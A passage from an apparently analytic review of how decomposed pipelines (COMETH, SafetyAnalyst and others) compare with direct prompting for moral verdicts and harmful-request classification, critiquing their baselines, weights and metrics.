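Morlat and colleagues tested three models and compared the pipeline with asking each model for a one-word verdict. Their headline figure for direct prompting is 30%, but their appendix appears to contradict it. The appendix gives averages of 44% to 46% for the largest model, Qwen 80B, and an average of 44% across all three models.

The average agreement in the appendix is higher than the headline figure, apparently because the appendix counts unusable answers as matches. Under one prompt, Llama 8B gave no usable answer to any of the 50 euthanasia scenarios, yet its listed agreement with people is 100%. Subtracting the unusable answers brings the average down to the headline figure. The table gives percentages averaged over prompts and actions.

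| Model | Direct, as listed | Unusable answers | Direct, after subtraction | COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 8 | 28 | 60 |
| Llama 8B | 51 | 35 | 16 | 57 |
| Qwen 80B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 59 |
| Average | 44 | 14 | 30 | 59 |

The 30% figure therefore counts every unusable answer as wrong. That is reasonable for scoring a product, but it mixes moral judgment with the ability to follow a format. Two of the five prompts also asked for a confidence score, and these produced the most unusable answers from both small models. Qwen followed the format every time, and the pipeline's advantage for Qwen is about 14.5 points instead of 30.

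Even that average hides differences between the actions. The first two columns below are for Qwen. The third uses features that Morlat and colleagues assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios, instead of the model's. The last shows how often the verdict would be right if every scenario were assigned to its own context.

| Action | Direct (%) | COMETH (%) | Hand-made features (%) | Correct context (%) |
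|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15 | 67 | 90 | 90 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 91 | 44 | 94 |
| Stealing | 34 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| Illegal protest | 62 | 54 | 94 | 98 |
| Lying to support | 59 | 35 | 32 | 78 |
| Lying for self-interest | 44 | 31 | 20 | 92 |

COMETH does much better than direct prompting on three actions and worse on the other three. It fails on lies because its features don't identify which context a lie belongs to, although the right context would usually give the right verdict.

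Always guessing an action's most common label would score at least 34%, because one of the three labels must cover at least 17 of the action's 50 scenarios. COMETH scores below this on lying for self-interest, where it averages 31% over all three models. Qwen's direct answers score only 15% on euthanasia, which suggests that Qwen uses the labels differently from the participants, for example by answering "neutral" where they answered "support".

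The constant guess could also score much higher than 34%. If people supported 45 of the 50 killings to protect, always answering "support" would score 90%, about the same as COMETH. Morlat and colleagues don't report this baseline, although they have made the scenarios public and one could calculate it by counting the labels.

### The pipeline saw the answers

COMETH uses human judgments at every stage after the first. The judgments determine the contexts, which in turn determine which scenarios the language model compares when it writes features. They also set the weights and supply each context's verdict. The directly prompted models saw no human judgments, so comparing them with COMETH cannot separate the benefit of breaking a case into features from the benefit of having human judgments.

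The test scenarios were not fully separate from the training data either. Morlat and colleagues held out two scenarios at a time when they fitted the weights, but they describe using all the scenarios to form the contexts and write the features, and they do not mention repeating those steps without the held-out pair. If they did not repeat them, the judgments on a test scenario helped to place it in a context, and the model wrote features to set that context apart. Features such as "smartphone after hours" look specific enough to pick out one or two scenarios.

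A side experiment gives another reason to check this. On a separate set of 50 thefts, COMETH's formula identified the right context 82% of the time, compared with 46% for a logistic regression on the same features. The formula may simply suit the task better. But it uses how common each feature is "across all scenarios belonging to that context", and if that count includes the test scenario, the formula has information that the regression lacks. Rebuilding the contexts, features and counts from the other 48 scenarios each time would settle the question.

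The most important missing baseline is a direct verdict from the same language model, given the same labels. Researchers could put the 48 labeled scenarios in the prompt as examples, or fine-tune the model on them, and then ask for a verdict on the other two. In the Delphi experiments, 30 examples raised GPT-3's three-label accuracy by 8 points. Examples could help Qwen even more on euthanasia if its main problem is how it uses the labels.

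A control that is easier to run would leave out moral features. COMETH's first stage already turns text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier could learn to predict people's verdicts from the same kind of lists for the full scenarios. If this classifier also reached 60% accuracy, COMETH's features would still make its verdicts easier to inspect, but they would not explain its accuracy.

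### How much do the exact weights matter?

Both pipelines use labels to fit weights, but a classic result in psychology suggests that fitted weights are often unnecessary. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared formulas with fitted weights to formulas that weight every variable equally. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

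| Outcome | People's own predictions | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students, 10 variables) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (111 students, 3 variables) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than people in all three studies and better than fitted weights in two. Even random weights did better than people, as long as each variable counted in the right direction. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of Dawes's examples, a model with only two variables. It correctly sorted 40 of 42 couples into happy and unhappy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love.

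This works because moderate changes to the weights barely change the ranking of the cases. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. According to Dawes, they start to outperform unfitted weights at about 15 to 20 cases per variable. The study of psychiatric patients had 78 cases per variable, and fitted weights did better there.

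Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. GPT-4 fits that description in the fishing experiment, where it estimated the consequences well but gave poor verdicts, but not on MoralExceptQA, where its direct verdicts were as accurate as the formulas'.

Equal weights can also be used when people disagree about values. In the 1970s, Denver's officials could not agree on how to weigh three properties of police bullets: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Researchers weighted them equally, had ballistics experts rate the bullets, and found one that all sides accepted. But the two risks were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect counted harm twice. Equal weighting still requires deciding which considerations are distinct, a moral question that also arose when Kaleido counted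 honesty and truthfulness separately.

Dawes's conditions fit Kwon and colleagues' pipeline fairly well. Most of the features have an obvious direction, since ruined art counts against a cannonball and a child's urgent need counts in favor. The cannonball study has seven vignettes per main feature, well below the range where fitted weights usually predict better. Putting the features on a common scale and adding them up might predict verdicts on new vignettes as well as the regression does. The sum would rank the cases, but researchers would still need some labels to set the cutoff between "not allowed" and "allowed". They could make the same comparison with SafetyAnalyst, which fits weights to harms and benefits when it judges requests to a chatbot.

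When Morlat and colleagues ran COMETH without fitting its weights, agreement with people typically fell to between a half and a third of its former level, or roughly 20% to 30%. Random guessing among three labels would do better on average. By Dawes's rule, fitting should have helped little for stealing, where COMETH has only two scenarios per feature.

The result does not refute Dawes, because equal weights require someone to decide first which way each variable points, and COMETH's features have no direction. "From neighbors", for example, is not a reason for or against a theft, and its weight controls how much it helps to identify a context, not how much it supports a verdict. Researchers could test equal weights on COMETH's scenarios by having the language model label each feature as favoring blame or support, then subtracting one count from the other. The results with hand-made features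 suggest that the choice of features would matter at least as much as the weights, since those features raised agreement on illegal protest from 54% to 94% but lowered it on killing to protect from 91% to 44%.

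## SafetyAnalyst: adding up harms and benefits

SafetyAnalyst also fits its weights to labeled cases, but it judges requests to a chatbot instead of people's actions. It lists the harms and benefits that could follow if the chatbot complied, rates each one, and adds up the ratings. If the total is above zero, it labels the request harmful.

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report that SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 of 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best specialized classifier they tested that predicts the label directly. SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes entirely from one benchmark. GPT-4 scored 81.6 when asked directly.

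### From a request to a list of effects

A language model first lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer could affect. For the question "What instigated the Rwandan genocide of 1994?", these include the user, genocide survivors and historians. For each stakeholder, the model lists actions that could harm or benefit them, then the effects of each action.

SafetyAnalyst sorts harmful actions into 16 categories, such as deception, privacy and criminal activities. It sorts harmful effects into 15 types, from death to ecosystem damage, with 15 matching types of benefit. Li and colleagues based these types on the work of John Rawls and Bernard Gert, whose rules Delphi-Hybrid uses.

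The model then rates the likelihood of each effect as low (under 30%), medium, or high (over 70%), and its extent as minor, significant, substantial, or major. It also classifies the effect as immediate or later.

### The formula

The harmfulness score is

H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

where the sum covers every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Each W is the weight of a category or rating, and γ contains discounts for later effects and for benefits. Beneficial actions have a weight of −1, so benefits lower the score. Li and colleagues fitted the formula's 28 adjustable numbers to 500 requests from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset, half of them harmful.

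The table shows a worked example for the question "How can I open a locked door without a key?", using invented ratings and weights. The discount column combines the discount for later effects (0.5) with the discount for benefits (0.08).

| Stakeholder and effect | Action | Likelihood | Extent | Discount | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners: stolen property | 0.6 (crime) | 0.3 (medium) | 1 (substantial) | 0.5 | 0.09 |
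| Homeowners: death in a break-in | 0.6 (crime) | 0 (low) | 1 (major) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person locked out: useful information | −1 | 1 (high) | 1 (significant) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Person locked out: money saved | −1 | 1 (high) | 1 (significant) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Total | | | | | −0.07 |

The total is below zero, so the request counts as safe. If the model had also listed tenants, with the same risk of theft, the total would be 0.02 and the request would count as harmful. The formula adds effects instead of averaging them, so dividing the same victims into more groups raises the score.

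The zero for a possible death matches the real weights, which are close to zero for any unlikely effect, however severe. The weights are also the same for significant, substantial and major harms, and they don't depend on the type of effect, so a likely death counts no more than a likely loss of reputation from the same category of action.

Li and colleagues give the example "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which scores −0.05 and narrowly counts as safe. Social harm to the victims adds 0.21, but their financial losses add only 0.07, because the model rated the losses less likely. They suggest that a business could give financial loss more weight, but the formula has no separate weight for it, so the business would first have to add one.

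### Where SafetyAnalyst wins and loses

The table gives F1 scores for four of the systems. WildGuardTest has ordinary requests and adversarial ones, which people have disguised to get past a filter.

| Benchmark | Requests | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | Llama-Guard-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 100 |
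| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 68.8 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 78.2 |
| Average, weighted by size | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 81.6 |

SORRY-Bench supplies 55% of the requests. Without it, SafetyAnalyst and WildGuard both average 88.3. If each row counted equally, WildGuard would lead 87.0 to 86.6. An earlier workshop version of *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) reported an average of 75 for the system, so its margin over other classifiers has also varied between versions.

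Only WildGuardTest includes safe requests. On the other benchmarks, F1 depends only on how many harmful requests a system catches, so a program that labeled everything harmful would score 100. Its weighted average would be at least 89.8, higher than that of any system in the table. SafetyAnalyst could therefore lead partly because it is more likely to label any request harmful. A fairer test would add safe requests to every benchmark and set each system's threshold to give the same rate of false alarms.

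On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of hand-written harmful requests on highly dangerous topics, SafetyAnalyst missed about 20 out of 100 and WildGuard missed one. On SORRY-Bench, which also contains only harmful requests, SafetyAnalyst caught about 61% and WildGuard about 41%.

Some of SafetyAnalyst's failures come from an incomplete list of harms and benefits. For example, when a user asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to infants under 12 months, it did not list the physical harm to the infants.

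### Is the comparison fair?

SafetyAnalyst is built on Llama-3.1-8B and WildGuard on Mistral-7B. This difference could affect their results on SORRY-Bench, where WildGuard failed on some requests in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. A model's command of these languages depends on its training text, not on whether it lists harms. SafetyAnalyst was also the best system at recognizing harmful requests presented with persuasive arguments, such as a claimed expert endorsement. Listing consequences may help more with those requests.

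SafetyAnalyst beats Llama-Guard-3, which has the same base model, by almost 17 points on average. But Meta trained Llama-Guard-3 on private data with its own list of risks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of decomposition.

WildGuard trained on 86,759 labeled examples from the same project as WildGuardTest, while SafetyAnalyst fitted its weights to only 500 labels. SafetyAnalyst still came within a point of WildGuard on the ordinary half of that test, which is good evidence that a decomposed pipeline can need far fewer labels. However, SafetyAnalyst also learned from 18.5 million stakeholders, actions, effects and ratings that larger models generated for about 19,000 requests. GPT-4 did slightly better than SafetyAnalyst overall without listing effects, so much of SafetyAnalyst's accuracy may come from information it got from those larger models.

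Li and colleagues don't report two baselines that would help compare the formula with direct prediction. One is how GPT-4o scores on WildJailbreak when asked directly about the same requests; the formula scored 91.8 on them when GPT-4o generated the effects. The other is how a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scores when trained to predict the labels directly.

### Which parts matter

Li and colleagues tested each part of the formula by randomly shuffling its values. For example, they shuffled the extent ratings across all requests before adding up the effects. The table shows the main results.

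| What they shuffled | WildGuardTest, ordinary | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Harms | 78.6 | 71.1 | 76.6 |
| Likelihood | 82.0 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Action category | 88.6 | 78.8 | 87.4 |
| Benefits | 89.9 | 79.6 | 88.5 |
| Extent | 90.7 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Immediacy | 90.5 | 80.5 | 89.3 |

Likelihood matters, but extent and immediacy contribute almost nothing. The 16 action weights, more than half of the formula's adjustable numbers, add only 1 to 2 points. Benefits add at most 1 point, so these tests hardly require the system to weigh harms against benefits.

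The formula may work largely by counting likely harms. Multiplying the published averages gives about 210 harmful effects for a harmful request and 90 for a harmless one, while the number of benefits differs much less. Counting would also explain why the verdicts can be fairly accurate even though people found only 54% of the listed harmful effects plausible. A useful baseline would count the harms rated highly likely and fit only a cutoff.

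### The cost of a long list

Generating the list of harms and benefits with GPT-4o took 2,981 queries and cost $3.20 for one request. Li and colleagues reduced this to two queries through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate larger ones. They trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the larger models' output, one to write all the harms and the other to write all the benefits. The small models lost little accuracy, reaching an F1 of 88.8 on WildJailbreak, between GPT-4o's 91.8 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 87.7.

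The distilled system still takes 6.12 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard on the same hardware. Running its two models in parallel would halve the system's time. The ablation suggests that dropping the benefits would save more, because it would remove one of the models with almost no loss on these tests. But an operator who wanted to give benefits more weight would have to keep that model.

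### Borderline requests

A later experiment gave both methods the same labels. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests, most of them borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. They refitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to the average ratings of 100 requests, showed the same requests and ratings to general models as examples, and tested every system on the other 50.

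| System | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, without the ratings | 36.4 |
| SafetyAnalyst, refitted | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1, without the ratings | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, with the ratings | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1, with the ratings | 25.4 |

SafetyAnalyst did little better than guessing, and the general models were about 10 points closer to people's ratings. Model size does not explain this gap. Qwen3-8B is as large as SafetyAnalyst's base model and had an error of 25.7, although it completed only 66% of its predictions. But Qwen3 is newer, and Li and colleagues designed SafetyAnalyst's score to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not to match a 100-point scale.

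The formula may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues also used a regression to predict the ratings from SafetyAnalyst's harm categories, Kaleido's values, rights and duties, and the level of harm at which another model wrote each request. The 42 features it selected explained 27% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 34% for 42 numbers summarizing Qwen3-4B's internal state. The readable features therefore retain much of the information that a simple formula could use.

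In that regression, psychological and social harm were associated with lower ratings after controlling for the other features. SafetyAnalyst cannot reproduce this pattern, because its formula has no weights for types of effect and every harm it counts raises the score.

### Classifiers that reason before they label

Many newer safety classifiers write out their reasoning and then predict the label, without scores or a formula. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reasoning for 127,000 labeled examples, then trained models to produce both the reasoning and the label. Their 8-billion-parameter model, which has the same base model as SafetyAnalyst, scored 89.2 on all of WildGuardTest. SafetyAnalyst's two scores on that test average about 86.

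Adding the reasoning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 74.7 to 81.0 across three moderation tasks. But the baseline trained only on labels looks weak, since its 8-billion-parameter version scored 67.5. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same base model and data, and got 81.4 both with and without reasoning. A label-only classifier with a third as many parameters reached 82.9 using about a hundredth of the compute. When Na generated the reasoning again and took a majority vote, only 5% of the verdicts changed.

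Reasoning can also make a classifier's confidence less useful. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, set a classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. It then caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning raised overall accuracy. Reasoning pushed the model's probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the model became as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. MoralCoT's subquestions had a similar effect.

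Classifiers released in 2026 differ in how much reasoning they write. ARBITER, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, considers both a safe and an unsafe reading of a request before deciding. Its successor, LR-Guard, replaces the written reasoning with hidden numerical representations. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, LR-Guard beat ARBITER in six of nine settings. *DT-Guard* uses structured reasoning during training but not when running.

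OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. According to the *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

### From harmful requests to moral verdicts

Results about harmful requests apply only partly to moral verdicts. The finding about labels probably applies best, because moral datasets also have their own conventions that a system can learn from examples. The finding about benefits probably does not apply, because in MoralExceptQA the benefit of breaking a rule often makes an exception acceptable, and a formula that nearly ignored benefits would fail there.

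Safety benchmarks may also be too easy to show how much reasoning or decomposition helps. Na found that a single weighted sum of a classifier's internal numbers already separates harmful from harmless requests well, and expects reasoning to help more when a decision involves several steps or rules that combine. Moral cases often have this structure. For example, whether a promise matters can depend on whether someone obtained it by fraud.

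SafetyAnalyst's formula also scores an answer mainly by its consequences, whereas a moral verdict may depend on a promise, a right or the person's intention. Li and colleagues acknowledge that summing harms and benefits will not be enough for safe decisions. They leave to future work the problems of how to weigh values that have no common measure and how to account for actions that matter apart from their effects.

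## Tests of the separate steps: finding considerations and adding them up

A decomposed pipeline can reach a wrong verdict because it failed to list the consideration that decides the case, or because it combined accurate scores incorrectly. The accuracy of the whole system doesn't show which error occurred. Researchers have tested each step separately, mostly by asking general language models to list what matters in a case, or to judge the parts and then the whole.

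In a 2025 experiment, several models listed considerations better than people did for tidy published cases, but three of the six did worse when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. Tests of how considerations combine show that the sum of separate ratings predicts most of a model's overall judgments, but errs in a consistent direction when one item is extreme.

### Cases that arrive already sorted

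*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all of the papers used short cases with the irrelevant details already removed. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Only a third of the papers tested whether models can tell which facts matter, and some of those did so indirectly, by changing a case and checking whether the verdict changed.

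The wording of a scenario does much to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. Verbs such as "steal" and "save" show what is at stake, and a closing question signals a dilemma. Readers also assume that a short story mentions only what matters.

The vignettes about Hank and his neighbor describe little beyond the damage, the payment or the threat. A pipeline that does well on them can score and combine considerations that a psychologist has selected, but it might still miss the one sentence in a long email thread that reveals somebody lied.

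### Five steps, judged separately

This concern is based on experiments in *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025). They asked models to list the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information would help. The first two tasks closely resemble how a pipeline lists and weights considerations.

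Six models and 22 people answered these questions for 12 published vignettes, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into strength scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

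GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding features, compared with 0 for the human answers, so raters would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o edit 12 unpublished stories to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows the published scores converted into the percentage of comparisons each model would win against the human answer. "Even" means the difference was not statistically significant.

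| Model | Finding features, published cases | Finding features, new cases | Weighing features, published cases | Weighing features, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | Even | 57 | Even |
| o1 | 56 | Even | 56 | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 47 | Even | Even |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 41 | 54 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45 | Even | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even | Even | Even |

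The models did better on the later tasks. On the new cases, no model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. This suggests that a pipeline built on these models would be weakest at its first step.

However, the two experiments differ in more than the irrelevant details. The published vignettes may have appeared in the models' training data, and the new ones had not. The human answers came from different people, and most of the raters in the second experiment lived in the United Kingdom, compared with 13% in the first. The new cases may also have been easier for GPT-4o because it had rewritten them.

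The differences are also modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest model on the new cases, would still win about four in ten comparisons against a human answer that researchers had picked as the best of several. The philosophers did no better than the other participants on any task. Either moral training adds little on these tasks, or raters cannot easily recognize a better list.

### Adding noise to the same case

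A cleaner test would add irrelevant material to a case and change nothing else. Much of the same team did this in a later benchmark, MORPH-1K (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*). They generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each case. They asked again after adding irrelevant details, a short emotional story, or an unrelated chat history.

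The test compared a model's two lists by converting each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, matching it with the most similar feature in the other list, and averaging the similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller and older model often scored about that low, so the measure can detect failures.

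The result is more encouraging than the 2025 experiment, but it shows only that noise barely changes the general content of a list, not that the list was right to begin with. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. They also did not compare the models with people on the noisy cases.

Averaging match scores can hide the type of error that matters most in a pipeline. Suppose a model lists ten features for the original case. After someone adds noise to the case, nine still match at 0.86, but the tenth is missing, and its closest match scores only 0.61. The average falls to 0.835, a change no larger than the normal variation between cases. If the missing feature decided the original case, the verdict could reverse.

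A stricter test would be to plant one decisive fact, such as a patient's refusal of treatment, in a long text and check whether the model's list of considerations includes it. Repeating the test on a copy without that fact would show whether the model drew on the text or listed consent only because it is usually relevant.

### What noise does to a list and to a verdict

MORPH-1K also found that noise often changed the number of features the models listed. The researchers interpret this as a change in format, because the same moral content can be listed as three items or five. But a pipeline that adds up the items can count a concern twice if it is split in two, so noise that makes little difference to a reader could still change the total.

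The 100-point budget from the 2025 experiment is one way to avoid counting a concern twice. If a model splits a concern into two items, it can split the points between them, so the concern's total influence stays the same. A pipeline that scores each item in a separate call has no shared budget, so it would need to group related items before adding their scores.

Noise also affects direct prediction. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, researchers added short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, to models' instructions before having them judge 500 situations from the Norm Bank. The stories shifted the probabilities of the verdicts by an average of 6 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of story. Unpleasant stories made models more likely to call other people's actions wrong. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context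 did not reliably reduce these effects.

The largest shifts occurred in a model with 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 consistently shifted less than the small models. MORPH-1K used the same emotional stories, but the lists of considerations from the eight models it tested changed little. Lists may be steadier than verdicts, or newer and larger models may be steadier at both. Asking the same models for both a list and a verdict on the same noisy cases would show which explanation is right.

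If lists of considerations are steadier, a pipeline could use its first step as a filter that passes only the relevant facts to the later steps. The story about the smell would then never reach the scorer. Kaleido lacks this protection because its scorer reads the full description each time. But too strict a filter would also remove facts that change a consideration's valence, such as whether someone consented.

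### Rating acts alone and in pairs

Once a pipeline has its list of considerations, it still has to combine their scores. The benchmark Moral Composition Arena tests this step directly. Zhang and colleagues had ten models judge single acts and then judge people who had each done two acts.

The 229 acts come mostly from published psychology studies. A language model labeled each act from −2, an extreme wrong, to +2, an extreme virtue, and its labels matched the median of three human annotators' labels 90% of the time. The researchers then chose 20 acts, one at each level except neutral for each of five moral foundations. They paired acts from different foundations to describe 160 people.

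The models made 29,134 choices in total, which determined the Elo ratings. Every rating starts at 1,000, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a rating. After each choice, the winner gains 32 × (1 − p) points, where p is the winner's predicted chance, and the loser drops by the same amount. If two acts both stand at 1,000, the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. An act at 1,100 that beats one at 1,000 gains only about 12 points, because the formula already gave it a 64% chance.

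### How close the sum comes

Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts each person's rating from the sum of the ratings of their two acts:

whole-person rating = β × (rating of act 1 + rating of act 2) + constant

The sums explained 73% of the variation, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.85. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, the sums would put about 83% of pairs of people in the same order as the whole-person ratings. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each person appeared in only 15 comparisons per model.

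But when one model rated a person higher than the sum predicted, other models tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.57 between their errors. Shared habits of judgment could explain this, but so could the design, because all ten models saw the same pairs of people in the same order, which can distort all their ratings in the same way.

Evidence from inside models also points to partial composition. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) located the internal patterns that open models use for six moral foundations, then examined dilemmas between pairs of them. The pattern for a dilemma resembled a combination of its two foundations 2.7 times as much as a combination of mismatched ones, but most of the variation in the dilemma patterns was specific to the conflict. This suggests that the two foundations do not fully determine how a model represents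 a dilemma, though that representation is not the model's verdict.

### The artificial judge

The slope β averaged 0.862 and was below 1 for every model. On average, a 100-point difference between two sums corresponded to a difference of about 86 points between the people. This could mean that models discount what they add, or that the rating procedure shrinks the differences.

To measure how much of the shortfall came from the procedure itself, Zhang and colleagues replaced each model with an artificial judge. The judge took the model's ratings of the single acts as true values, added them perfectly, and always chose the person with the higher total. Running it through both rounds of comparisons gave an average slope of 0.973 instead of the correct value of 1. The procedure accounts for about 0.03 of the shortfall, and correcting for it raises the models' average slope to 0.889.

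A language model may choose differently when given the same pair again, whereas the artificial judge always makes the same choice. Inconsistent choices add random error to the ratings of the single acts, and random error in a predictor makes a fitted line less steep. This could explain some of the remaining shortfall.

A slope below 1 is mostly harmless for a pipeline, because shrinking every total by the same proportion leaves the cases in the same order, and the pipeline can adjust its cutoff to match. Errors that affect some combinations more than others are more harmful because they change the order.

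### When one act is extreme

The clearest error of this type involves people who did one extremely virtuous thing and one minor wrong. For example, someone pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car and suffered burns, but also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. The comparison group is people who did two slightly virtuous things, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich.

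The people with an extreme virtue were rated 35 Elo points higher than the other group, although the two groups' average sums were almost identical (2,119 and 2,120). That lead corresponds to winning 55% of comparisons. The true preference may be stronger, because ratings can't move far apart in 15 comparisons.

The mirror image of this pattern appeared for wrongs. People with two minor wrongs were rated higher than people with one extreme wrong and one minor virtue, although the sums for these two groups were less closely matched.

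A pipeline with a coarse scale would make a larger mistake. If it added the labels, the rescuer would score 2 − 1 = 1 and the rule-enforcer 1 + 1 = 2, so it would rank the rule-enforcer higher. Squaring the scores while keeping their signs gives the rescuer 4 − 1 = 3 and leaves the rule-enforcer at 2, which restores the models' order. An additive formula can therefore handle extreme considerations if its scale separates minor from extreme ones widely enough.

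### Do the models fail to add, or does Elo fail to measure?

The 35-point gap may reflect the scale as much as the models, because Elo records which option wins but not by how much. A model that always picks a rescue over a sandwich produces the same wins whether it gives the rescue twice the weight or a hundred times the weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a value of 10 to the rescue, 3 to a minor virtue and −2 to a minor wrong, and adds these values without error. It would score someone with the rescue and a minor wrong at 8, and someone with two minor virtues at 6. If the Elo ratings of these acts were 1,150, 1,060 and 970, both people's ratings would sum to 2,120. The model would appear to give the extreme act a bonus because it scored the rescuer higher despite the equal Elo sums, even though it had only added its own values.

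Zhang and colleagues partly address this. When they removed acts that had won or lost every comparison, whose ratings were most likely to understate them, the gap grew to 43 points. The gap also remained when they allowed a curved relationship between the sum and the whole, and when they compared only people whose sums were within 20 points of each other. But the last two checks still rely on sums of Elo ratings, so they would not detect distortion in the ratings of the separate acts.

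Researchers could use the existing choices to settle whether the models add values. They would estimate a value for each of the 20 acts directly from the comparisons between people with two acts, then test whether any set of values, added together, reproduces those comparisons. If one does, the models do add, but on a scale that the single-act comparisons did not capture.

When a model in a pipeline scores considerations in isolation, it is likely to understate the extreme considerations. A formula fitted to verdicts on whole cases can correct this if it has a separate weight for each level of severity, as SafetyAnalyst's does.

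With two acts per person, the experiment also can't distinguish adding from averaging. Someone known for a heroic act worth 10 and a small kindness worth 2 has a total of 12 and an average of 6. Someone known only for the heroic act scores 10 either way, so the kindness raises the total but lowers the average. Zhang and colleagues cite human studies in which averaging describes judgments of character well. The distinction matters more in a pipeline, where the lists of considerations vary in length, than it did in this experiment.

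### Whether people give extreme acts extra weight

Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons to 25 participants. In five of these comparisons, the two people described had sums that were far apart. For example, one compared a judge who defied death threats and rescued a family with someone who enforced a rule and gave away a sandwich. Participants agreed with the models in 91% of their choices on these five comparisons.

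The other five compared an extreme virtue plus a minor wrong with two minor virtues, and these divided people but not the models. Participants agreed with the models on only 62% of these choices (95% confidence interval 49% to 76%), so the data are compatible with an even split.

It is unclear whether the models' departure from a plain sum is a mistake or an improvement. A pipeline that scored the two people equally would miss a slight majority, if there is one, but it would reflect people's disagreement better than ten unanimous models do. The choice to add the extra weight may depend on whether the designer wants to match the majority or show how divided people are.

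The reason for the extra weight may not apply to actions. A rescue from a burning car is evidence of unusual courage, so it helps predict what the person would do next time. Considerations for and against a single action do not reveal character in this way, though they can interact in other ways, as when a threat excuses an act that would otherwise be wrong. A pipeline for judging actions may therefore not need a correction of the same size.

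### Separate scores in real disputes

*BayesBench* comes closer to judging actions. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 split 100 Reddit posts about personal disputes into pieces of information, marked whether each piece on its own would help or hurt the narrator's case, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The table averages the published figures for the early, middle and late parts of the posts.

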